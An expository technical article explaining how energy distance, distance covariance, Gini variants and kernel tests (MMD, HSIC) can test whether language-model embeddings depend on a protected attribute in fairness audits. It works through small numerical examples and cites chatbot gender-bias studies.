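# Distance-Based Independence Tests for Auditing Whether Model Embeddings Depend on a Protected Attribute

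## What it means to audit embeddings for dependence on a protected attribute

A fairness audit of a language or image model checks whether the model behaves differently towards different groups of people. Some audits turn each of the model's outputs into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and test whether the embeddings for one group, such as women, have the same distribution as the embeddings for another, such as men. Energy distance and distance covariance suit this test because an auditor can compute both using only the distances between pairs of embeddings.

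Suppose a chatbot receives the same question several thousand times: a marketing manager has a job offer and wants to know what to negotiate for. The messages are identical except that half carry women's names and half carry men's. Prompts that differ only in a signal of the group are called swapped prompts. The auditor embeds every answer, which gives two clouds of points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and tests whether the clouds differ by more than chance would produce.

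In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) ran an experiment very close to this one, but compared the models' advice instead of clouds of embeddings. In the larger of their two studies, they sent 80,000 queries to four models and signalled gender only through first names and pronouns. Every model recommended a higher salary target to men than to women. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, at $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B the smallest, at $1,594. The models also ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and stock options and relocation assistance higher for men. Of the 25 negotiable terms they ranked, only "wellness programs" showed no significant gender difference.

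An audit that recorded only the salary figure would have missed the second finding. Born and colleagues could look for it because they had first run 6,000 open-ended queries, extracted 139,151 raw mentions of employment terms from the answers and sorted them into a taxonomy. In those answers, 80% of the mentions of childcare support went to women and 89% of the mentions of client engagement went to men. A test on embeddings is meant to detect such differences without the auditor having to decide beforehand what to count. A positive result is evidence that the two groups' embeddings differ, but it does not show whether salary, childcare or tone is responsible.

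### Embeddings, encoders and protected attributes

An encoder is a model that turns a text or image into an embedding. *LLM-Assisted Content Conditional Debiasing for Fair Text Embedding* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) writes the encoder as a function f that takes a text and returns a vector Z of d real numbers.

*A Pilot Study into Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Dwyer, Francis and Tyagi, 2025), a research note from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, gives the basic reason why distances between such vectors are meaningful for single words. An early method, word2vec, trains a small neural network to predict a word from the words around it, or the reverse, and uses the learned weights as the word's vector. Words that appear in similar contexts therefore get similar vectors, so "bathroom" is near "bathtub". A sentence embedding can be as simple as the average of its word vectors,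 though newer encoders use transformer networks such as BERT. Closeness therefore reflects similar use, which need not be the similarity an auditor cares about. For example, two answers that differ only in a salary figure may have nearly identical vectors.

A protected attribute, A, is a characteristic such as sex, race or age on which law or policy restricts unequal treatment. Its values define the groups, and an auditor can combine several attributes into one, so that two sexes and four races make eight groups. Audits of chatbots usually vary a signal of the attribute, most often a name. Names are imperfect signals because, as Born and colleagues point out, they can suggest race, age or social class as well as gender. Names also miss differences in how people write. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) rewrote 427 real workplace prompts in two styles, one with more and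 one with fewer of the hedges, tag questions, collective pronouns and expressive adjectives that sociolinguists associate with women. Prompts with more of these features tended to get plainer and less formal replies. When the researchers instead varied the gender of the name with which the user asked to sign off, almost nothing they measured in the replies changed.

The same paper shows why an auditor has to specify which embeddings a test is about. So far the embeddings have represented a model's outputs, but a model also represents its inputs internally, as vectors it computes while processing a prompt. Van Koevering and Field took these vectors from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model with 28 layers and 3,072 numbers per layer, and trained a simple classifier to predict from them whether the sign-off name was a woman's or a man's. At the fifth layer, the classifier was right 71.7% of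 the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

So the internal representations depended on the gender of the name, while the outputs apparently did not. However, by the paper's stated default, the output results come from GPT-4, not the model whose representations were tested. The output comparison also used scores such as word count and readability, so it could have missed a change in the substance of the replies. Even so, a model that reads a name has to represent it somehow, and dependence at that stage doesn't by itself show that users get different answers. Testing outputs requires a separate encoder and permission to query the model, while testing internal representations requires access to the model's internals.

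### Independence as the null hypothesis

A statistical test starts from an exact claim, the null hypothesis, and measures how badly the data fit it. Here the null hypothesis is independence: the embeddings have the same distribution in every group. In symbols, for every region B of the embedding space and every two groups a and b,

P(Z ∈ B | A = a) = P(Z ∈ B | A = b).

The claim concerns whole distributions because a chatbot's answers vary randomly, so one pair of answers proves very little. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) give an example in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, a study from OpenAI. A user asks for project ideas in "ECE", which ChatGPT sometimes takes to mean education and sometimes engineering. Suppose each reading comes up half the time, whatever the user's name. If we pair a random answer given to a woman with one given to a man, then in a quarter of pairs the woman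 gets education and the man gets engineering, which looks like a stereotype, and in another quarter the reverse happens. We can see that the name has no effect only by comparing the distributions. (In the study's actual example, ChatGPT's distribution did vary with the name, until changing "5" to "some" in the prompt made it the same for both.) Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, use the same null hypothesis for any change to a prompt, namely that the distribution of outputs stays the same.

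Independence of embeddings extends demographic parity, also called statistical parity. Demographic parity applies to a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to invite a candidate to interview, and requires the rate of "yes" to be equal in all groups. Eloundou and colleagues observe that it does not apply where nobody makes a classification decision, as in career advice. If Z is independent of A, so is anything a program computes from Z alone, so every yes-or-no classifier that reads only the embedding satisfies demographic parity. Conversely, if Z is more likely to fall in some region B for one group than for another, the classifier that outputs "yes" when Z is in B violates demographic parity. The null hypothesis is therefore equivalent to demographic parity for all such classifiers at once, which is a much stronger requirement than parity for a single hiring decision.

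Two related criteria, separation and conditional independence, require independence only after conditioning on another variable. Separation conditions on the true label, so a classifier that satisfies it has the same true-positive and false-positive rates in every group. It is of little use for career advice, which has no true label. Conditional independence requires the embeddings to have the same distribution in every group once the auditor holds stated content fixed, such as the question asked. In an example from Deng and colleagues, "he is a teacher" and "she is a teacher" have the same content. Conditional independence is often closer to what an auditor wants to know, but it is much harder to test.

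### P-values, false positives and power

Any two finite samples of embeddings differ a little, even if the chatbot ignores names completely, so the auditor needs to know how large a difference chance alone produces. A permutation test can estimate this by repeatedly shuffling the group labels and recomputing the statistic.

Suppose an auditor has eight answers, four to women and four to men, and a statistic T that grows as the embeddings of the two groups move apart. There are 70 ways to label four of the answers "women" and the other four "men". The auditor computes T for all 70, and the p-value is the share of them in which T is at least as large as it is for the real labels. If swapping the two labels leaves T unchanged, as it does for energy distance, the real labeling always has the same T as its swapped version, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03.

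The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of a statistic at least as large as the one observed. People often misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. It also does not measure the size of a difference. Among the four models in Born and colleagues' second study, the smallest salary gap relative to the spread of the recommendations was a modest 0.14 standard deviations, but with 20,000 queries per model, its p-value was still below 0.001.

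The auditor chooses a threshold in advance, commonly 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below it. The false-positive rate is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true, and with a valid test it is at most the threshold. The expected number of false positives grows with the number of tests. Eloundou and colleagues divided chatbot use into 66 tasks, and an auditor who tested each one separately at 0.05 should expect about three false positives from a chatbot that treats names identically.

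Power is the probability of rejecting when dependence is present. It rises with the number of answers and the size of the difference, and it can be zero. With three answers per group, there are only 20 ways to split the six answers into two groups, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20 and a test at the 0.05 threshold can never reject, however large the difference. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a "no-power zone" for small groups, where a test cannot reject fairness whatever the model does. The thesis argues for hypothesis tests over the common practice of computing one disparity and comparing it with a fixed cut-off, such as the four-fifths rule, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. A fixed cut-off ignores sample size, and Ferrara finds that it flags noise in small intersectional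 groups, such as older women of one ethnicity, and misses significant disparities in large ones.

### Why assume no distribution and avoid a single score

Many textbook tests compare averages, and with small samples they rely on the data following a bell curve. The "ECE" answers would form two clumps, one about education and one about engineering. Suppose the women's answers split evenly between the clumps, while every man's answer fell exactly halfway between them, such as a project on teaching electronics. The men's and women's averages would be the same, but their distributions would be very different. The auditor also has no good way to check whether data in a thousand dimensions follow an assumed distribution. Rauba and colleagues stress that their test makes no such assumption, which removes one possible source of error.

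Giving each answer a single score causes a different problem, because the score can miss differences it doesn't measure. Software can rate how positive a text is, for example, but an answer that steers Mary towards nursing and one that steers John towards medicine (a contrast that Eloundou and colleagues use) can be equally positive. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 uses a score that targets stereotypes. OpenAI ran over 600 prompts with names such as Ashley and Brian, had GPT-4o rate the differences between the replies for harmful stereotypes, and reported one number, harm_overall. This number is useful for comparing models and, unlike a raw difference between clouds, bears directly on harm. But it covers only what the grader classifies as a harmful stereotype. It is unclear whether a grader would flag parental leave placed near the top of a sensible list, and Born and colleagues describe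 the advice they collected as individually plausible.

Other scores have missed differences that a second method found. Eloundou and colleagues had a language model grade replies on nine criteria, including accuracy and clarity, and found no significant gender difference in quality. A separate procedure that searched for distinguishing features did find differences, though human raters did not always agree with it. Dwyer and colleagues measured how far word vectors lean along one "bias direction", then removed that lean with a known technique. The score fell as intended, but a classifier could still predict from the altered vectors which way a word had leaned before.

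A sentiment score reduces each answer to one number before anyone compares the groups. Energy distance and distance covariance also end in one number, but they compare the full embeddings and summarise only the comparison. Neither approach can recover information the encoder dropped. Rauba and colleagues state that when their own test, which uses the cosine similarity between embeddings, fails to reject, it has found no detectable shift under that similarity, and the texts themselves may still differ.

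### The audit argument

To get from a set of embeddings to a conclusion about fairness, an auditor needs six premises.

1. **The embedding keeps the behaviour of interest.** If the model treats two groups differently in a way the auditor cares about, the embeddings have different distributions in those groups.
2. **The statistic is zero only under independence.** With unlimited data it would be zero if the embeddings had the same distribution in every group, and above zero otherwise.
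3. **The p-value is valid.** When the null hypothesis is true, the test rejects it no more often than the chosen threshold allows.
4. **The test has power.** When a dependence large enough to matter is present, the test will probably reject with the number of answers the auditor has.
5. **The difference is not due to content.** The embeddings do not differ merely because, for example, the groups asked different questions.
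6. **The dependence matters for fairness.** The difference wrongs or disadvantages someone.

When an auditor rejects independence and calls the model unfair, that conclusion depends mostly on whether the p-value is valid, whether content has been ruled out as an explanation, and how dependence relates to fairness. Clearing the model after failing to reject independence depends mostly on the encoder, the statistic and the power of the test.

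## Energy distance and distance covariance

Energy distance can serve as the statistic in a permutation test because it grows as two groups of embeddings move apart. It combines three average distances: between an answer given to a woman and one given to a man, between two answers given to women, and between two answers given to men. If both groups receive the same mix of answers, the three averages are equal. If the mixes differ, the between-group average is larger than the mean of the two within-group averages, and energy distance is twice the difference.

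### Energy distance

Let X and X′ be two independent embeddings from the women's distribution, Y and Y′ two from the men's, and d the distance between embeddings, usually the straight-line (Euclidean) distance. Writing E for the expected value,

energy distance = 2E d(X, Y) − E d(X, X′) − E d(Y, Y′).

The first term is not enough alone. If a chatbot has a varied style, its answers lie far apart whoever asks, so E d(X, Y) can be large even if names don't affect its answers. The other two terms measure this variety within each group and are subtracted. The between-group term is doubled to balance the two within-group terms. According to *Equivalence of Distance-Based and RKHS-Based Statistics in Hypothesis Testing* (Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues, 2013), Székely and Rizzo introduced the measure in 2004, and Baringhaus and Franz introduced it independently the same year.

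For example, suppose the encoder produces a single number per answer, giving 0 and 1 for two women's answers and 2 and 5 for two men's. The between-group distances are 2, 5, 1 and 4, which average 3. The average within a group includes all ordered pairs, even each answer paired with itself, so it is (0 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.5 for the women and (0 + 3 + 3 + 0)/4 = 1.5 for the men. The energy distance is therefore 2 × 3 − 0.5 − 1.5 = 4.

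This combination can never be negative, though the reason isn't obvious. *Distance Covariance in Metric Spaces* (Lyons, 2013) presents the fact as an old puzzle. Given n red points and n blue points in space, the task is to show that the distances between points of opposite colours, summed over ordered pairs, are at least as large in total as the distances between points of the same colour. In one dimension, energy distance equals twice the area under (F − G)², where F(x) is the share of women's answers at or below x and G(x) is the same share for men. Since a square cannot be negative, neither can the energy distance. In the example, the gap between F and G is 0.5 from 0 to 1, 1 from 1 to 2, and 0.5 from 2 to 5. The area under the squared gap is 0.25 + 1 + 0.75 = 2, so the energy distance is again 4.

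The same reasoning extends to embeddings with many dimensions. The length of a vector is proportional to the average length of its projections onto lines in every direction, so the energy distance between two clouds is proportional to the average energy distance between their projections. It is zero only if the clouds have the same distribution along every line, which implies that their full distributions are identical. This argument is specific to straight-line distance. With another distance, an energy distance of zero guarantees identical distributions only if the distance has what Lyons calls strong negative type.

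Energy distance has the units of the embedding. Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2019) note in *Estimating Feature-Label Dependence Using Gini Distance Statistics* that doubling every embedding doubles the energy distance, while rotating the space leaves it unchanged. A value of 4 therefore means little by itself, and an auditor can't compare values from two encoders with different scales. Stone (2026) makes the same point in *PTED*, a paper on a software package for energy-distance tests, and adds that stretching some dimensions more than others also changes the result.

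### Biased and unbiased estimates

The within-group averages above include the distance from each answer to itself, which is always zero. These zeros lower the averages and so raise the energy distance. Stone's software leaves them out, which raises the women's average to 1 and the men's to 3, and the estimate falls from 4 to 6 − 1 − 3 = 2.

If the two groups have the same distribution, the true energy distance is zero, but the estimate that includes the zeros has an expected value of Δ(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where Δ is the average distance between two independent answers and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of answers in the groups. This bias is about 2% of Δ with 50 answers from one group and 5,000 from the other, and 0.04% with 5,000 from each. An auditor who used this estimate to rank several minority groups by how differently a model treats them would tend to put the smallest groups at the top.

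Shuffling the labels in the four-point example shows the bias. There are three ways to split the points into two pairs. The biased estimate is 4 for the actual split and 2 for each of the other two, so it is positive even when the labels are shuffled. The unbiased estimates are 2, −1 and −1, which average to zero. An unbiased estimator must sometimes fall below zero when the true value is zero. When the groups are of equal size, both versions rank the shuffles identically and give the same permutation p-value, but the bias still matters when an auditor reports the size of a difference.

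### Distance covariance

Many protected attributes have more than two values, and some, such as age, are numeric. Distance covariance handles these cases because it works with pairs of answers. It is large when answers whose embeddings are far apart also tend to have attribute values that are far apart. Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov (2007) introduced it in *Measuring and Testing Dependence by Correlation of Distances*. The calculation has three steps.

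1. Compute the distance dᵢⱼ between the embeddings of every two answers i and j, and the distance gᵢⱼ between their attribute values. With groups, gᵢⱼ is 0 if the two answers belong to the same group and 1 if they do not.
2. Double-centre both tables. From each entry, subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then add the mean of the whole table. This turns dᵢⱼ into Dᵢⱼ and gᵢⱼ into Gᵢⱼ.
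3. Multiply the tables entry by entry and average the products: dCov² = (1/n²) Σ DᵢⱼGᵢⱼ.

Centring is needed because an unusual answer is far from everything, whichever group it belongs to. After centring, a positive entry marks two answers that are further apart than one would expect from how remote each is, and a negative entry marks two that are closer. In the four-point example, the average distances from 0, 1, 2 and 5 to all four points are 2, 1.5, 1.5 and 3, and the overall mean is 2. The answers at 1 and 2 are 1 apart, so their centred entry is 1 − 1.5 − 1.5 + 2 = 0. The full table of centred distances is:

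| | Woman, 0 | Woman, 1 | Man, 2 | Man, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Woman, 0** | −2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| **Woman, 1** | −0.5 | −1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| **Man, 2** | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| **Man, 5** | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −4 |

The centred label distances are −0.5 for two answers in the same group and 0.5 for two in different groups. The same-group entries of the table add up to −8 and the different-group entries to 8, so the products of the entries and the label distances add up to (−0.5)(−8) + (0.5)(8) = 8. Dividing by the 16 entries gives dCov² = 0.5.

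Papers differ in what they call "distance covariance". Székely and colleagues use the term for the square root, which would be about 0.71 here, while Lyons works with the squared quantity. An auditor comparing published values should check which one each paper reports.

Székely and colleagues start from a different-looking definition that explains why the measure detects every kind of dependence. The characteristic function of a random vector Z is f_Z(t) = E exp(i⟨t, Z⟩), where ⟨t, Z⟩ is the inner product of t and Z. It determines the distribution of Z completely. With the attribute A coded as a vector, Z and A are independent exactly when their joint characteristic function equals the product of the separate ones. Distance covariance adds up the squared failures of this equality:

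dCov² = ∫∫ |f_{Z,A}(t, s) − f_Z(t) f_A(s)|² w(t, s) dt ds.

For an embedding with m dimensions and an attribute vector with q dimensions, the weight w(t, s) is 1/(c_m c_q |t|^{1+m} |s|^{1+q}), where c_m and c_q are constants. This weight turns the integral into distances. Expanding the square produces terms in cos⟨t, Z − Z′⟩, and the integral of (1 − cos⟨t, z⟩)/|t|^{1+m} over all t is c_m times the length of z. Székely and colleagues prove that the integral, computed with the sample's own characteristic functions, exactly equals the double-centred average. They also show that an integrable weight would be a poor choice, because the rescaled measure could be arbitrarily close to zero for dependent variables whose ordinary correlation is zero.

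### The unbiased version and distance correlation

The double-centred average has the same upward bias as the first estimate of energy distance. Székely and Rizzo (2013), in *Partial Distance Correlation with Methods for Dissimilarities*, remove it by changing the centring and the divisor. From each off-diagonal entry they subtract its row sum and column sum, each divided by n − 2, and add the sum of all entries divided by (n − 1)(n − 2). They set the diagonal to zero, multiply the two tables entry by entry, sum the products, and divide by n(n − 3) instead of n², so the method needs at least four answers.

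For the four points, the unbiased estimate is 2/3, which is larger than the biased estimate of 0.5. This can happen because an unbiased estimator only has to be right on average. Over the three possible splits, the unbiased estimates are 2/3, −1/3 and −1/3, which average zero, while the biased estimates are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. A negative estimate has no real square root, and *The maximum distance covariance of bounded random vectors* (2023) mentions the usual workaround of replacing it with zero.

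Distance correlation removes the units by dividing dCov² between embedding and attribute by √(dCov²(Z, Z) × dCov²(A, A)), where dCov²(Z, Z) is the distance covariance of the embedding with itself. The result lies between 0 and 1, and with Euclidean distances it is 0 only under independence. For the four points it is 0.5/√(2.25 × 0.25), or about 0.67. Székely and colleagues again take the square root, which gives 0.82. Because the distance covariances are biased, the ratio is too, and it is positive on average even for independent variables. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), a study of misalignment between language models and their intended impact, uses the bias-corrected ratio for this reason.

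### How the two measures are related

For a categorical attribute, distance covariance is a weighted sum of energy distances. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2018), in *A New Gini Correlation between Quantitative and Qualitative Variables*, state the identity, and it takes only a few lines to derive. Let (Z, A), (Z′, A′) and (Z″, A″) be three independent answers with their groups. In terms of expected distances,

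dCov² = E[d(Z, Z′) g(A, A′)] + E d(Z, Z′) × E g(A, A′) − 2E[d(Z, Z′) g(A, A″)].

Under the 0/1 distance, g is one minus an indicator that equals 1 when the two groups match. After this substitution the ones cancel, and only the indicators remain:

dCov² = 2E[d(Z, Z′) 1(A = A″)] − E[d(Z, Z′) 1(A = A′)] − E d(Z, Z′) × P(A = A′).

Now split each term by group. Let p_k be the share of answers in group k, and let Z_k and Z_k′ be independent embeddings from that group. The event that A and A″ are both k has probability p_k². It places Z in group k but leaves Z′ free to come from anyone, so it contributes p_k² E d(Z_k, Z) to the first expectation. The second expectation receives p_k² E d(Z_k, Z_k′), because there both answers come from group k. The last term receives p_k² E d(Z, Z′). Together,

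dCov² = Σ_k p_k² [2E d(Z_k, Z) − E d(Z_k, Z_k′) − E d(Z, Z′)].

The bracketed term is the energy distance between the embeddings of group k and those of all groups together. A test based on distance covariance thus compares the conditional distribution of embeddings given each group with their marginal distribution. The two distributions are equal for every group exactly when embedding and group are independent. The derivation uses no particular properties of d, and Zhang and colleagues prove the same result for any distance that comes from a kernel.

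With two groups, the formula simplifies further. If women's answers make up a share p, the overall distribution is a mixture of p parts women's and 1 − p parts men's. The difference between the women's distribution and the overall one is then 1 − p times the difference between the women's and the men's. Energy distance grows with the square of such a difference, so the women are at (1 − p)² times the women–men energy distance from the whole, and the men are at p² times it. Weighting these by p² and (1 − p)² gives

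dCov² = 2p²(1 − p)² × energy distance.

Both formulas give 0.5 for the four points, as before. The women's answers are on average 1.75 from the pooled points, so their energy distance to the pool is 2 × 1.75 − 0.5 − 2 = 1. The men's answers are on average 2.25 from the pooled points, so their energy distance is 2 × 2.25 − 1.5 − 2 = 1. Weighting each energy distance by p_k² = 0.25 and adding gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The two-group formula gives 2 × 0.25 × 0.25 × 4 = 0.5.

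Panda, Shen and colleagues (2019) prove in *Nonpar MANOVA via Independence Testing* that the two-group relation also holds exactly in finite samples, with the factor 2n₁²n₂²/n⁴, when the estimates include the zero distance from each point to itself. Shuffling labels doesn't change the group sizes, so the factor stays constant and both statistics give the same permutation p-value. An auditor who compares only women and men can therefore use either statistic.

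With three or more groups, the test depends on how the attribute is coded. Coding the groups as 1, 2 and 3 and using ordinary distance puts group 3 twice as far from group 1 as group 2 is, which makes no sense for race. The 0/1 distance treats all groups as equally far apart. That may also be wrong for combined attributes, since a white woman and a Black woman share one characteristic while a white woman and a Black man share none. Panda and colleagues describe a "multiway" coding in which the distance grows with the number of labels on which two observations differ. In their simulations, it raised power when the true differences followed that pattern and lowered it when they did not.

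### The effect of group size

The factor 2p²(1 − p)² is 0.125 when the groups are equal in size and about 0.0045 when one group supplies 5% of the answers. The same energy distance of 4 therefore gives a dCov² of 0.5 in the first case and 0.018 in the second. Raw values from two such audits would differ by a factor of about 28 entirely because of the groups' shares of the sample, even though the difference between the groups' embeddings is just as large in both.

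The p_k² in the general formula is the source of the problem. Distance covariance compares the joint distribution of embedding and group with the product of the separate distributions, and group k has a probability of only p_k in both. A small group therefore has a small difference, which the measure then squares. Dang and colleagues propose the Gini distance covariance, which compares the conditional distributions with the marginal one directly and weights each group by p_k instead of p_k²:

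Gini distance covariance = Σ_k p_k × (energy distance between group k and everyone).

This equals the average distance between any two answers minus the weighted average distance within groups. For two groups, it is p(1 − p) times their energy distance, and for the four points it is 1. Dividing it by the average distance between any two answers, which is 2 here, gives a Gini correlation of 0.5. Dang and colleagues interpret this ratio as the share of total variation that lies between groups, like R² in an analysis of variance.

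| Share of the smaller group | Factor for dCov² | Factor for Gini distance covariance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.051 | 0.16 |
| 5% | 0.0045 | 0.0475 |
| 1% | 0.0002 | 0.0099 |

Gini weighting reduces the effect of group size but does not remove it, and neither does distance correlation. For two groups, dCov²(A, A) is 4p²(1 − p)², so dividing the numerator of the squared distance correlation by the square root of this term gives p(1 − p) times the energy distance, which is the Gini distance covariance. To describe how differently a model treats a small group, an auditor should report an unbiased estimate of the energy distance itself.

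None of this changes the p-value for two groups, but it can with three or more. Panda and colleagues show that dCov² is then a weighted sum of the energy distances between pairs of groups, where the weight for groups s and t is p_s p_t (p_s + p_t − Σp_k²). This weight is negative for a pair of small groups when a third group is dominant. Suppose a majority group receives 90% of the answers and two minorities receive 5% each, and each minority is at an energy distance of 1 from the majority. If the two minorities receive identical answers, dCov² is about 0.012. If their answers differ from the majority's in opposite directions, so that any answer more common for one minority than for the majority is rarer for the other, the energy distance between the minorities is 4 and dCov² falls to 0.005. The statistic is less than half as large even though the answers differ more across groups, because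 the opposite departures cancel in the overall distribution. The Gini version weights each pair by p_s p_t, which is always positive, and it rises from 0.09 to 0.10.

In *Asymptotic Normality of Gini Correlation in High Dimension*, Sang and Dang (2022) recommend the Gini version for unbalanced data with three or more groups because large groups dominate dCov². The case for using it with two groups is much weaker. Zhang and colleagues prove that the probability of the Gini statistic missing a dependence that distance covariance detects falls exponentially as the sample grows. But their comparison applies the same cut-off to both statistics, and the Gini statistic estimates a larger quantity whenever there is dependence. A permutation test gives each statistic its own cut-off, and with two groups the advantage disappears.

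### Kernel versions: MMD and HSIC

Machine-learning researchers often test for the same differences with kernels. A kernel k(z, w) is a measure of similarity between two points that behaves like an inner product. The maximum mean discrepancy, MMD, compares average similarity within and between groups:

MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2E k(X, Y).

This looks like energy distance with the signs reversed, as one would expect when similarity replaces distance. For years, however, nobody had established the exact link, because the weight function behind distance covariance is not integrable and the standard theorem for constructing kernels does not apply to it. Sejdinovic and colleagues solved the problem by building the kernel from the distance. They pick any reference point z₀ and define

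k(z, w) = ½[d(z, z₀) + d(w, z₀) − d(z, w)].

Substituting this into the formula for MMD² cancels every term that contains z₀ and leaves E d(X, Y) − ½E d(X, X′) − ½E d(Y, Y′). Energy distance is therefore 2 × MMD². In the four-point example with z₀ = 0, the kernel is the smaller of the two numbers. Its average is 0.25 for the women, 2.75 for the men and 0.5 between the two groups, so MMD² = 0.25 + 2.75 − 2 × 0.5 = 2, half the energy distance of 4.

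The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) is the squared MMD between the joint distribution of two variables and the product of their marginal distributions. Sejdinovic and colleagues prove that dCov² equals 4 × HSIC when the HSIC kernels are built from the distances used in dCov. Both distances must be of negative type, meaning that they satisfy the inequality in the red-and-blue puzzle.

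Conversely, any kernel that keeps distinct points distinct defines a distance-like function, k(z, z) + k(w, w) − 2k(z, w), and MMD² with that kernel is half the energy distance under that function. The widely used Gaussian kernel falls from 1 towards 0 as two points separate, so its distance-like function levels off at 2, whereas Euclidean distance keeps growing. With the Gaussian kernel, two answers that are already very different therefore count about the same as two that are even further apart.

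An auditor who runs "an energy test" and "an MMD test" on the same embeddings is running one family of tests with two distances. The results can still disagree because the defaults differ. In the software that Panda and colleagues provide, distance correlation uses Euclidean distance, while HSIC uses a Gaussian kernel whose width is the median distance between points. Sejdinovic and colleagues found that other members of the family can be more powerful than the standard energy distance. The auditor therefore has to defend the choice of distance or kernel, whether the test goes by its statistical or its machine-learning name.

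### Computing cost

All of these statistics use the distance between every pair of answers, so the computation grows with the square of the number of answers. The salary experiment by Born and colleagues collected 20,000 answers per model, which gives about 200 million distances for each model. A full 20,000 by 20,000 table takes 1.6 gigabytes at four bytes per entry, and pooling all 80,000 answers would take 16 times as much memory.

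A permutation test can compute the distances between embeddings once and reuse them for every shuffle because, as Stone points out, shuffling changes the labels and not the embeddings. For n answers and m embedding dimensions, computing the distances takes on the order of n²m operations, and each shuffle then takes only about n².

*Fast Computing for Distance Covariance* (2014) presents an algorithm that takes O(n log n) steps, but Dang and colleagues note that it applies when the data are one-dimensional. The algorithm relies on sorting, so it works for a single score per answer but not for embeddings.

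Stone offers a shortcut that works in many dimensions. The program picks some of the answers as landmarks and measures distances only from these to the rest. With 500 landmarks and 20,000 answers, it computes about 10 million distances instead of 200 million. The test stays valid if the program shuffles labels separately within the landmarks and within the remaining answers. The shortcut reduces the test's power, so a landmark test that fails to reject is weaker evidence of independence than a full test on the same answers.

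## Which distances and encoders can detect every group difference

Some distances can give an energy distance of exactly zero even when two groups receive different answers, and collecting more answers doesn't fix this. Cosine dissimilarity, a common way to compare text embeddings, is one such distance. Euclidean distance avoids the problem because it has strong negative type. An auditor can often repair a distance that lacks this property, or switch to a statistic that doesn't need it, but neither step can recover differences that the encoder discards.

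### Negative type and strong negative type

A distance d has negative type if the energy distance computed from it is never negative. An equivalent definition is that for any points x₁, …, xₙ and any numbers α₁, …, αₙ that add up to zero,

Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼ d(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ 0.

If α is 1/n₁ for each of n₁ women's answers and −1/n₂ for each of n₂ men's answers, the left-hand side is minus the energy distance. A distance of negative type has strong negative type if its energy distance is zero only for identical distributions. Lyons considers only distributions whose average distance from a fixed point is finite, which is always true of embeddings of bounded length.

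Isaac Schoenberg proved in the 1930s that d has negative type exactly when each point x has a vector φ(x), possibly infinite-dimensional, such that d(x, y) = |φ(x) − φ(y)|². The energy distance is then 2|E φ(X) − E φ(Y)|². An energy test therefore compares the average of φ in the two groups, and what it can detect depends on how much information φ keeps about each answer. For Euclidean distance, φ(x) can record which side of every flat boundary x lies on. Its average over a group then determines the group's distribution along every line, and therefore its full distribution.

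### Lyons's theorem and its converse

Lyons proves that if the distance between embeddings and the distance between attribute values both have strong negative type, then a distance covariance of zero implies independence. The 0/1 distance between groups has strong negative type because the double sum above reduces to −Σαᵢ², which is negative unless every αᵢ is zero. In an audit of groups, the guarantee therefore depends only on whether the distance between embeddings has strong negative type. *Errata to "Distance Covariance in Metric Spaces"* (Lyons, 2018) fills a gap in the proof and adds a technical condition, separability, which every finite-dimensional embedding space meets.

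Conversely, if the distance between embeddings lacks strong negative type, distance covariance misses at least one form of dependence on a two-valued attribute. Suppose first that the distance has negative type but not strong negative type. Then there are two different distributions, μ₁ and μ₂, whose energy distance is zero. Suppose a model draws its answers to women from μ₁ and its answers to men from μ₂, with equal numbers of each. The answers depend on gender, but dCov² is zero because it equals one eighth of the energy distance.

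If the distance lacks even negative type, some pair of distributions μ₁ and μ₂ has a negative energy distance. Suppose that for women the model draws from μ₁ with probability γ and otherwise outputs x₁, and that for men it draws from μ₂ with probability γ and otherwise outputs a different answer, x₂. The energy distance between the two groups' outputs is 2d(x₁, x₂) at γ = 0, which is positive, and it is negative at γ = 1. Because it changes continuously with γ, it is zero for some γ in between, where the two output distributions still differ.

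The proof shows that an undetectable difference exists, but not that any real model produces one. A permutation test keeps its false-positive rate whatever the distance, so a rejection is still evidence of a difference. An unsuitable distance undermines only a failure to reject.

### Why cosine dissimilarity sees only the averages

Cosine dissimilarity is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. If u and v have length 1, then |u − v|² = 2 − 2u·v, so their cosine dissimilarity, 1 − u·v, is half their squared Euclidean distance. Let m_X and m_Y be the average embeddings of the two groups. Independent draws satisfy E(X·Y) = m_X·m_Y and E(X·X′) = |m_X|², which gives

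energy distance = 2(1 − m_X·m_Y) − (1 − |m_X|²) − (1 − |m_Y|²) = |m_X − m_Y|².

In other words, φ(x) is just the embedding itself, up to scale. Every difference that leaves the average embedding unchanged disappears.

For example, suppose the embeddings lie on a circle. Half of group A's answers are at 0° and half at 180°, and half of group B's are at 90° and half at 270°. The two groups never receive the same answer, but both groups' average embeddings are at the centre of the circle.

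| Distance | Average between groups | Average within A | Average within B | Energy distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine dissimilarity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Angle, in radians | 1.57 | 1.57 | 1.57 | 0 |
| Euclidean | 1.41 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |

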